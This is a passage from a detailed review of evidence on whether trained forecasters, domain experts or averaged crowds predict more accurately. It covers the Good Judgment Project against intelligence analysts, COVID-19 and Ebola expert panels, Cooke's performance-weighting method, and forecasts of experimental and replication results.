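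The results are also weaker evidence of transfer between subjects than "a wide range of topics" suggests. The median question was open for 82 days, and the questions were typically about political and economic events that newspapers cover. Someone who can forecast both oil prices and Zimbabwean politics has shown that the skill transfers within current affairs. IFP's reviewers accept that in a field as technical as research mathematics, outsiders may not even understand the question.

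Some knowledge also mattered within the tournament. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. Atanasov and colleagues list intelligence, thinking style, effort and past performance among the traits that research has linked to accuracy. Their algorithm also gave extra weight to volunteers who had done well on the political knowledge test.

An organiser with good records can mostly avoid dilution by weaker forecasters. In the ordinary team polls, the algorithm gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times as much weight as the median one. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that in the fourth year, an algorithm of this kind that combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers was about as accurate as the market of superforecasters alone. The difference was not statistically significant, which does not prove that the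 two were equal, but the result suggests that weaker forecasters reduce accuracy only slightly when the algorithm can identify them.

Domain experts usually have no accuracy scores for an algorithm to use. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that the US intelligence agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates, so even an analyst with a long career may have no score. IFP's reviewers make the best argument for trained forecasters on this point. Even if the best expert would beat the average forecaster, an organiser who can't identify the best expert has to choose between the best forecaster and an average expert.

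### The 30% claim

The most famous comparison between trained forecasters and specialists involves intelligence analysts. In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepted communications and other secrets. His source was a participant in the project, and he named no study.

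Later writers usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament, and several colleagues. Ignatius could not have relied on the paper's finished results because fewer than 20% of its questions had closed when his column appeared.

Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which the agencies had run on their classified network since 2010. Government employees used the market to trade points instead of money. By the time its funding ended in 2020, about 4,300 people had made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. Between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, 139 questions appeared in both the market and the tournament. On those questions, the market had a mean daily Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better). The project's best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7% lower based on the unrounded scores.

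The agencies' forecast was the market price, while the project's came from an algorithm called All Surveys Logit. The algorithm combined recent forecasts from the project's polls, weighting each by the forecaster's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. It then moved the combined probability away from 50%.

Those polls included ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. After critics raised the point in 2022, Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no forecast from superforecasters alone. Atanasov and colleagues (2024) still cite Goldstein's team for the stronger claim that elite forecasters in team polls beat professional analysts who had classified information.

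Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how about twenty methods had performed, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is. But several other methods came within 2% of it, so choosing afterward explains little of the gap.

### Better people or better arithmetic?

technicalities and colleagues argue that much of the gap may come from how each side combined its forecasts. When they looked at the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market, they found that it had performed about as well as the analysts' market. IFP's later review puts the advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

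The analysts' market may also have had too few active traders. A market price is most useful when many people are ready to correct it, but a classified market can admit only people with security clearance. Organisers can keep such a market working with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price based on earlier trades. In the project's version, buying 100 shares in a new market at $50 raised the price to $59.87. If few people are watching a question, one careless trade can leave the forecast wrong for days.

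The scoring may also have helped the project. The Brier score for a single forecast is strictly proper, but averaging it over the days that a question stays open can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a question runs for ten days, unless the event happens first. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it will happen on the first day, and no chance after that. If it happens, the first day's forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only a tenth. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by submitting 53% on the first day, despite believing 10%. The project rewarded its poll forecasters using this average, while both markets rewarded traders in ways that did not create the same incentive. technicalities and colleagues note that this could have affected the project's polls, but do not estimate by how much.

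Yagudin reasoned that a better algorithm probably explained the polls' success, because the project's market and polls drew on roughly the same people. But Atanasov and colleagues report that all the active superforecasters that season were in the team polls and none were in the project's market, which weakens this explanation. The project's market therefore roughly matched the analysts' market using people the project had not yet selected.

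The next season's scores also suggest that who was forecasting mattered more than whether they used a poll or a market. Superforecasters beat ordinary volunteers by 20% or more with either method, while polls beat markets by only 6% among ordinary volunteers and 10% among superforecasters. If the analysts had lost only because they used a market, the gap should have been smaller than 35%. But the agencies' market may have been thinner than the project's, and the questions were different, so this comparison is not conclusive.

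Good Judgment's reply compares superforecasters with the analysts indirectly. All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market in the third year, and in the fourth it was about as accurate as a market of superforecasters. So a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. This assumes that All Surveys Logit and a superforecaster market would have compared the same way in both years, and that they were equally accurate in the fourth year because the difference between them was not significant. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler call this the closest comparison that current data allow. They also say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

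### How well analysts forecast

Even a fair contest between the two markets might not be a good test of domain expertise. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on government forecasting, noted in a comment on the 2022 review that analysts usually specialise, while the tournament's questions covered a wide range of subjects. A specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble, on which they would not count as a domain expert. Analysts could choose their questions, so many may have kept to their own fields, but some may have treated the market as a game or a chance to try something new.

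Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared the forecasts in analysts' routine intelligence reports with those of the agencies' prediction market. Analysts often write that something is "likely" or that there is "a fair chance" of it, without giving a number. Five analysts who had not worked on the reports gave their own forecasts on a set of questions, then read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. The prediction market was significantly more accurate than these estimates, and reading the reports did not make the five analysts more accurate on average.

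This comparison is between two sets of specialists' forecasts. If its result is right, asking analysts for probabilities and combining them works better than reading their reports, and a trial that used written reports to represent the experts would understate how well they can predict.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, thought the evidence too weak for that conclusion. The five readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Mandel found that the accuracy of the readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they inferred from the reports. The scores may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

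Mandel and Alan Barnes had already measured the accuracy of analysts' forecasts in work published in 2014. In Policy Options, Mandel wrote that the results justified cautious optimism about the intelligence community's geopolitical forecasts, but also highlighted a calibration error, underconfidence, which was greater on forecasts that mattered more to policy. An underconfident analyst might give a 70% probability to events that happen 85% of the time.

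Tetlock's specialists did little better than guessing, so they look much worse than these analysts. The questions may explain some of the difference, since analysts can often choose what to forecast, while Tetlock set the questions for his specialists. Underconfidence also does fairly little harm in a mixed pool, because an organiser who knows about it can move the analysts' probabilities away from 50%. No such adjustment helps people who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones.

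Secret information can give analysts an advantage too. IFP's reviewers recall that US officials called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021, and later very high. Metaculus users did not put the risk of invasion above 50% until mid-February, and on 18 February they gave Russian troops only a 15% chance of entering Kyiv. This is one case, which the reviewers chose because the officials were right, and not all Metaculus users are superforecasters.

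### Whether a pool would have done better

Goldstein's team had most of what it needed to test the mixed pool, because analysts and outside forecasters had answered the same 139 questions over the same months. Averaging the market price with the project's forecast each day and scoring the result would have shown whether the analysts added anything. Neither the 2022 review nor Good Judgment's reply reports a score for such a pool. Tetlock's study did not test one because it had no group of trained forecasters.

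Outsiders would struggle to calculate the score now because much of the information about the agencies' market is classified, although the project's forecasts are public. Even Good Judgment does not know which 139 of that year's 161 questions were on the agencies' market.

The agencies did little to combine the two sources informally. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the internal market while it ran, and none of the 25 knew of any attempt to use the project's polls in a finished report. When asked how to make such programmes permanent, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% to doubts or ignorance about how accurate the forecasts were. Samotin and colleagues see crowd forecasts as a complement to ordinary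 analysis, not a replacement for it.

Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi assess a real-money prediction market that ran in 2023 and 2024, including its calibration, in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* To test the mixed pool with a market like this, researchers would need scholars or officials to forecast the same questions.

For the 2013–14 comparison, the published scores allow a rough guess. The answer depends heavily on which of the disputed gaps is right:

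| Forecasters' advantage over analysts | *r* | With equal weights, *c* must be below | With ideal weights, *c* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7%, the project's best algorithm against the analysts' market | 1.24 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 10%, IFP's fair comparison | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On yes-or-no questions, the luck both groups share in how events turn out can by itself push the correlation between their errors above 0.9. At the larger gap, an equal-weight pool would therefore probably have done worse than the project's best algorithm. At the smaller gap, the pool could have done better or worse, depending on how often the analysts' secret information led them to make different mistakes from the volunteers.

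## The case for relying on domain experts

Intelligence analysts may forecast well when they know something that outsiders don't. People who favor relying on domain experts think specialist knowledge gives a similar advantage on technical and new questions in general. In February 2020, anyone predicting deaths from COVID-19 had to judge how fast the virus spread, how many infections the tests missed and how much restrictions would slow it. There were few comparable pandemics from which to take a base rate, so skill with probabilities was of limited use without knowledge of epidemics.

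Supporters of this view accept that experts are often overconfident, but argue that overconfidence is easier to correct than ignorance. The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers in about an hour, whereas an epidemiologist trains for years. An organiser can also test experts on questions with known answers and give less weight to those who do badly. Once this is done, they argue, adding trained forecasters who don't know the subject would make the combined forecast worse, because their errors would be much larger than the experts'. Supporters can also point to some AI benchmarks, on which domain experts have predicted results more accurately than superforecasters.

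### Disease modellers in early 2020

For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), McAndrew and Reich surveyed 41 specialists in modelling infectious disease about the US epidemic, in 13 rounds between February and May 2020. About 19 took part in each round, and the researchers combined their answers in an equally weighted linear pool. The surveys began before any large-scale computational model of the US epidemic was public.

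In mid-March, when the country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. The eventual count was 336,802. In late March, a model that the federal government used was still predicting 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

The panel was closer than that model but also underestimated deaths. Across five surveys, its central estimate ranged from about 150,000 to a little over 250,000. Its uncertainty ranges always included the true figure, but they were very wide, with lower ends as low as 6,000 and upper ends as high as 1.7 million.

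Each week the panel also predicted how many cases the US would have reported by Sunday. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was 51% too low on average. In the other nine, the average error was only 2.5%, but overestimates must have offset at least one large underestimate. According to Recchia and colleagues, the fifth survey's 80% range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and the true count was 33,404. The panel began receiving feedback on its earlier forecasts on 9 March, which may have helped, but it also had more data by then.

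The pool's wider 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the outcome all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the ranges were perhaps too wide, but the evidence for this is weak. If each week were independent, a perfectly calibrated panel's 90% ranges would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time.

Some of the panel's success came from averaging, because individual experts did worse than the pool. In the first five surveys, the median expert's forecast of weekly cases scored below an "unskilled forecaster", a benchmark that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values any expert had proposed. The pool ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, and no regular participant had a better average rank.

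The experts also seem to have shared some errors. When the researchers asked what share of infections had been confirmed as cases, the pool's median estimate was between 6% and 16%, in line with computational models of the time. Three of four studies from 2021 estimated far more infections, and some of their figures implied that testing might have confirmed as little as 0.1% of them. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the experts had relied on the early models. If so, a larger panel of modellers would probably have made the same mistake.

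The panel also answered questions about policy, where understanding transmission should be especially useful. It predicted daily cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington three to five weeks ahead, with and without relaxed restrictions. For the scenario closer to what each state did, the forecasts missed by 18%, 23% and 5%. But the researchers had to judge which scenario was closer, and nobody can score a forecast for a policy that a state did not adopt.

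### Experts and the public

McAndrew and Reich's panel had no comparison group of non-experts. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues put four questions to 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK laypeople. The experts, recruited through social media, included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people in more than one category. Everyone gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The researchers also separately analysed the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

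The table shows each group's median guess and, in brackets, the share of people whose range contained the outcome.

| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Highly numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
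| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

Experts and laypeople both underestimated deaths and infections and were overconfident. A well-calibrated person's ranges should have contained about three of the four outcomes. The average was 1.8 for experts, 0.7 for highly numerate laypeople, and 0.5 for all laypeople.

The experts did better on every question, but their lead was small on deaths, the only outcome that officials counted directly. The researchers calculated the other three outcomes from fatality-rate estimates that Imperial College London published that October. The experts' lead over highly numerate laypeople on deaths was statistically significant when the researchers measured error in numbers of deaths, but not when they measured it as a ratio.

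The results were similar when Recchia's team combined each group's ranges into one probability curve and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. The experts' curves scored 22% lower than the highly numerate laypeople's on deaths and 10% lower on infections, but 72% and 83% lower on the two fatality rates. The researchers suggest that the experts may simply have known the early published estimates of these rates. The experts' knowledge clearly helped, but more with facts about the virus than with predicting the epidemic.

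The highly numerate laypeople in the survey were not trained forecasters and had little incentive to be accurate. Recchia's team declines to conclude that experts without forecasting practice would beat outsiders who have it, and cites a Metaculus group that appears to have outperformed disease modellers. The survey is good evidence against replacing experts with numerate laypeople, but it doesn't show whether a ministry should prefer experts to trained forecasters.

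### Experts against models in an Ebola outbreak

Experts may also know about local conditions that are missing from the data. During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fighting or flooding could interrupt efforts to contain the virus. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from 15 experts, mostly from the World Health Organization and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, with those from two mathematical models. About half of the 40 interviews were with people who were in the outbreak area or had been there in the previous two weeks.

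For each local health zone, experts placed 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, on possible numbers of cases in the following month. The researchers converted these into probabilities of at least 2, 6, 10 and 20 cases. Both models predicted cases in a zone from recent cases there and elsewhere. One allowed infection to spread between any two zones, but less easily over longer distances, while the other allowed it to spread only between neighbours.

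Overall, the average of the experts' probabilities had a Brier score similar to the models'. In four of the five months, the models did better at predicting whether a zone would have at least two cases, and adding them to the experts' forecast improved the forecast at that threshold. In March, when no zone reported a case, the experts did much better. The experts tended to expect too many small flare-ups and too few large ones. In January they gave the zone of Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22.

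Experts could also name other zones they thought were at risk. Across the zones outside the main survey, the experts' average forecast beat the models every month, and adding the models made that average less accurate. This fits the claim that local knowledge matters, but the experts may have scored well mainly by leaving quiet zones off their lists. Only two of those zones reached the two-case threshold in any month, and only 2 of that month's 10 experts had named them.

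The comparison also covers only the end of the outbreak, and some experts gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the models received their final data. Experts may also have seen the models' forecasts on a public dashboard. The study supports using experts alongside models, but it included no trained forecasters, so it doesn't show whether outsiders with the same maps and case counts could have matched the experts.

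### Weighting experts by a test

These studies support the claim that knowledge helps, but also confirm that experts can be badly overconfident. The best-known method for dealing with this overconfidence is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) explains how it works.

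The analyst starts with about ten seed questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. In a study of food poisoning for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

For each question, experts typically give three values. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value, and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions.

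The calibration score measures how well the answers match those percentages. If there are *N* seed questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of answers that fell in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

2*N* × the sum of *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) over the four intervals

The result is zero when the shares match exactly and rises as they diverge. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Suppose one expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of ten answers. The formula gives 1.5, and the calibration score is 0.68. An overconfident colleague's intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six answers fall outside the range from low to high. The formula then gives 15.0, and the score is 0.002.

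The information score measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are, compared with a background distribution that usually spreads probability evenly over a range covering everyone's answers. Halving the width of an expert's ranges roughly doubles the score, whether or not the ranges contain the truth.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst scales the weights to add up to one and uses them in a linear pool on the questions of interest. Information scores in a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. Even with twice the first expert's information score, the overconfident colleague would get only about 0.5% of their combined weight.

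Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the pool the best score on the seed questions. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight, so the forecast from a panel of a dozen can come from just one of them.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 530 experts in 49 studies. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, which shows that expert forecasts need some correction.

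Performance weights will look good on the seed questions used to calculate them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how well they perform on other questions, and whether the method encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. According to Cooke (2008), Clemen believes that performance weights have no significant advantage over equal weights beyond the seed questions.

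To check this, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pool on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split, so a study with ten seed questions produced 45 tests. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

But the measure of success was the classical model's own score, which is calibration multiplied by information. All of the improvement came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so neither pool did badly, but someone who cares mostly about calibration would have little reason to weight the experts by performance.

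The weighting also improved point predictions less than the headline figure suggests. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the middle of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from the middle of the equally weighted pool. The ratio of these figures implies that equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights. Most of the benefit came from asking for ranges and pooling them. On the beef question, the average of the middle values was 533, while the middle of either pool was close to the true answer of 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that experts' point forecasts contain such extreme errors that their average may not stabilize as more experts are added.

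Cross-validation leaves a further doubt because each test uses only a few questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the researchers left out. Cooke's team acknowledges that cross-validation supports the method in general rather than any particular set of weights.

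The researchers therefore tested more directly whether experts really differ. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of the panel's answers, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. However, shuffling cannot distinguish lasting skill from anything that affected one person throughout the session, such as tiredness or a set of questions that happened to suit them.

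Some critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise reliably enough to base weights on it. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to one critique, objects that the critics ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. The two epidemic studies give the critics some support. McAndrew and Reich found that performance weights did not significantly improve their panel's forecasts, because no expert was consistently better from survey to survey. Munday and colleagues likewise found no expert who did consistently well. Both studies collected forecasts over several months, as a ministry might, whereas experts answer seed questions in a single sitting.

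### Reputation and accuracy

An organiser would not need seed questions if eminent experts were reliably more accurate. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether they are in *Expert Status and Performance*, with 123 professionals in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields at six workshops. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions in their field, then answered five to ten of them.

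People agreed closely about who the best experts were, even when they had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. But colleagues' ratings had no statistically significant correlation with the size of people's errors, either before the groups discussed the questions (correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22) or afterwards (−0.47 to 0.12). A negative correlation means that people with higher ratings were more accurate.

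The workshops had only 13 to 25 participants each, so they could easily have missed a modest relationship. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. After discussion, five of the six correlations were negative, and the average of all six was about −0.2. Status may therefore be a slight guide to accuracy, but it is a poor way to identify the most accurate participant.

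Other studies had similar results. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about natural resource management. Their title, age and employer made no clear difference to their performance, though those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, accuracy had no detectable relationship with education, publications or experience, but it correlated moderately with numeracy.

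Supporters of domain experts can reply that these findings are evidence against relying on reputation, not against relying on expertise. The workshops compared more and less eminent professionals and did not include trained forecasters from outside the field. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate experts is to test them. Cooke similarly writes in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, that good expert forecasting is not associated with citations or status.

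This reply brings the supporters of domain experts closer to those who prefer trained forecasters, since both now want to choose people by measured accuracy. They still disagree about how to measure it. Seed questions come from the relevant field, but Cooke accepts that ten of them can reveal only gross differences between people, whereas a long forecasting record can reveal finer ones. An organiser could give trained forecasters the same seed questions as the experts to see how much their lack of specialist knowledge reduces their accuracy on that subject.

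## The case that averaging matters more than who is averaged: forecasts of research results

Some researchers who run large experiments now ask colleagues and outsiders to predict the results before they are published. Both groups answer the same questions, nobody can look up the answers, and the results soon arrive. This comes close to giving specialists and non-specialists the same seed questions. These studies also offer the best support for the view that averaging forecasts improves accuracy more than choosing the forecasters does.

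Averaging removes individual slips but not the errors a group shares. Supporters of this position claim that a crowd of specialists has about as much shared error as a crowd of reasonable outsiders. If so, an organiser should spend money on recruiting more people rather than finding better ones.

### How much averaging helps

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis measured the gain from averaging forecasts of seven large randomised trials, which tested policies such as cash transfers in Kenya, job-skills training for women in Jordan and vaccination campaigns in Sweden. Each trial had its own panel of forecasters, mostly economics faculty and PhD students. The 863 forecasters made 9,295 predictions of the size of the policies' effects.

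Otis drew random crowds of different sizes from each panel and averaged their predictions. For 161 pairs of policies, he then checked whether the policy a crowd expected to work better had done so in the trial. A coin toss would be right half the time. Accuracy was 65% for individual forecasters, 82% for crowds of 10, and 86% for crowds of 30. Among pairs whose results differed clearly, crowds of 30 were right 92% of the time.

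In the Swedish trial, a payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by only 0.7. Individual forecasters picked the payment 55% of the time, but crowds of 10 picked it 95% of the time. A majority vote among ten people who are each right 55% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right only 62% of the time. Averaging does better because it uses the size of each prediction. The forecasters who favoured the payment probably expected a large difference, while many of the others expected a small one or none.

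Larger crowds are not always better because, as Otis explained to a questioner, their forecasts converge on the whole panel's average belief. If the 52 forecasters for the Swedish trial had favoured information on average, larger crowds would have been wrong more often than smaller ones. Otis's panels also included no outsiders, so his results show the value of averaging economists' forecasts but not whether the forecasters needed to be economists.

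### Academics, students and online workers

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked economists, psychologists, students and members of the general public to predict the results of the same experiment. Nearly 10,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair. The experiment had 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. One version paid a bonus two weeks late, another gave money to the Red Cross, and another only told people that many others had scored more than 2,000 points.

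Forecasters saw the average scores for three versions: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. They then predicted the average score in the other 15. Individually, the 208 academics missed by 169 points on average. The average of their forecasts missed by 93, which was more accurate than 96% of them. Most of this gain came from the first few people, since averaging five academics' forecasts reduced the error to 114.

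More specialised knowledge did not help the academics. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited researchers were no better than others. Academics who had published on the topic of one version did slightly worse on it than on the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. The academics had wrongly expected the most cited among them to do better and PhD students to do worse.

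The table compares the academics with four other groups who answered the same survey. The errors are in points, so lower is better.

| Group | One person's error | Error of an average of 5 | Error of an average of 20 | Error of the whole group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 114 | 99 | 93 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 168 | 113 | 98 | 92 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 116 | 94 | 88 |
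| 160 MBA students | 198 | 129 | 111 | 101 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 170 | 150 | 147 |

The undergraduates' forecasts are the best evidence for the position. A single undergraduate was noticeably less accurate than a single academic, but the average of 20 undergraduates was slightly more accurate than the average of 20 academics, because more of the undergraduates' errors cancelled out. The diversity decomposition shows this by subtracting the spread of a group's forecasts from their average squared error, which leaves the squared error of the group's average. For the undergraduates, that was 60,271 minus 50,502, or 9,769. For the academics, it was 49,822 minus 37,216, or 12,606.

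With only 15 results to predict, the five-point gap between the two crowds is best read as a tie. Even a tie supports the claim that researchers' training added little once enough people were averaged. Going from one academic to 20 would have raised accuracy by 70 points, and replacing all 20 with undergraduates would have changed it very little.

The online workers' forecasts are evidence against the claim that averaging matters more than who is averaged. The typical worker did worse than someone guessing at random between 1,500 and 2,200, who would miss by 224 points. The average of five workers' forecasts was only as accurate as a single academic's. On this measure, the average of five academics' forecasts was more accurate than the average of 762 workers'. Adding hundreds of workers to the first 20 reduced the average's error by just three points, because most workers shared the error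 that remained.

### Ranking treatments and stating their size

The result reverses when the task is to rank the 15 versions. DellaVigna and Pope measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is correct and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order. The academics' average forecast scored 0.83 and the online workers' scored 0.95. Random crowds of 208 workers still scored 0.94, so crowd size does not explain the difference. Individual academics and workers ranked the versions about equally well, scoring 0.41 and 0.42 respectively.

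| Average forecast of | Error in points (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 93 | 0.83 |
| Online workers | 147 | 0.95 |

Both results can be true because a forecaster who guesses 150 points too low on every version makes large errors but still gets the order right. The online workers came close to doing this. A quarter of them gave forecasts that were at least 200 points too low on average, while almost none of the academics did. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that the survey may have caused some of this. Forecasters answered by moving a slider that started at the low end, and people who put in less effort may not have moved it far enough.

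The academics' forecasts, by contrast, were only 41 points too low on average, but they were wrong about particular versions. Their largest error was on a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, a tenth of the lowest rate they had seen. They expected it to produce the lowest score of the 15 versions, at 1,657. The actual score was 1,883, ahead of four other versions. DellaVigna and Pope allow for errors like this in their model, and say that such errors could come from a shared misreading of earlier research. Outsiders who had not read that research would not make errors for that reason.

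Correcting the online workers' general pessimism would have made them more accurate than the academics on both measures. DellaVigna and Pope's model divides forecasters into a good type, whose forecasts are about 25 points too low on average, and a poor type, whose forecasts are about 193 points too low. It classes 32% of the workers as the good type, which implies that the workers' forecasts were about 139 points too low on average. Adding 139 points to their average forecast would have cut its mean squared error from 23,660 to about 4,300. The equivalent correction for the academics, 41 points, would have cut the error of their average forecast only from 12,606 to about 10,900.

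An organiser could not have known those exact corrections beforehand, but could estimate them by asking the same people about a few similar experiments with known results, much as Cooke uses seed questions to weight experts. This would work only if their forecasts were too low by a similar amount each time.

Whether forecasters need to rank effects or estimate their size depends on the decision. A ministry choosing between two reminder letters needs to know only which will work better, and a crowd of online workers may be good enough at predicting that. To decide whether a letter is worth the postage, the ministry needs to know the size of the effect. An organiser can get both from one survey by asking for sizes and then ranking them, but the group that is better at one may not be better at the other.

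### Choosing the better outsiders

DellaVigna and Pope also tested whether they could pick out accurate forecasters early. One of the 15 versions paid 4 cents per 100 points. Forecasters already knew the scores for 1 cent (2,029) and 10 cents (2,175), so a sensible guess had to fall between them. The actual score was 2,132. People who did well on this question also did better on the rest. Among online workers, being 100 points closer on this question went with errors about 31 points smaller on the others. The reduction was 24 points for students and 10 for academics.

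The researchers combined this early answer with other signs of ability, including how long people spent on the survey and how confident they were. They used nine tenths of a group to estimate how these signs related to accuracy, then predicted the accuracy of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. They then selected the 20% with the highest predicted accuracy.

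The average forecast of 20 online workers chosen this way missed by 81 points, and that of 20 students chosen this way missed by 76. The average forecast of 20 ordinary academics missed by 101 on the same questions. Choosing among the academics this way did not improve their forecasts. Online workers chosen without the early answer were not as good.

DellaVigna and Pope's "superforecasters" were chosen for answering one easy question well, whereas Good Judgment's have a record of hundreds of scored forecasts. The question may also have measured attention more than forecasting skill, since anyone who read the three known results could work out a reasonable answer. However, accuracy on most of the other versions also predicted accuracy elsewhere, so the 4-cent question was not a special case. Offering another 258 workers up to $5 each for good forecasts did not improve accuracy.

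These results complicate the claim that the choice of people matters little. Choosing the best fifth of the online workers cut the error of a 20-person average from about 150 points to 81, a larger reduction than adding any number of unselected workers could achieve. People's earlier answers were a good guide to who would forecast well in a crowd, while membership of a university faculty was a poor one. That favours choosing people by measured accuracy, as supporters of trained forecasters would.

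### Predicting whether findings will replicate

Researchers have also forecast the results of replications, in which a new team repeats a published study to see whether it gets the same result. Many replications do not. Four projects used prediction markets to forecast which of 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. Marcoci and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* that the final market prices were on the correct side of 50% for 73% of the findings. Most traders had or were studying for a PhD in a related field.

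Forecasts were less accurate for some other kinds of study. In a later set of 22 tests of whether established theories held in new settings, researchers' prediction markets and surveys were right only half the time. Experts also forecast the results of repeating five cancer studies in mice. None of the five replicated, and the experts correctly predicted whether the new result would be statistically significant just 30% of the time.

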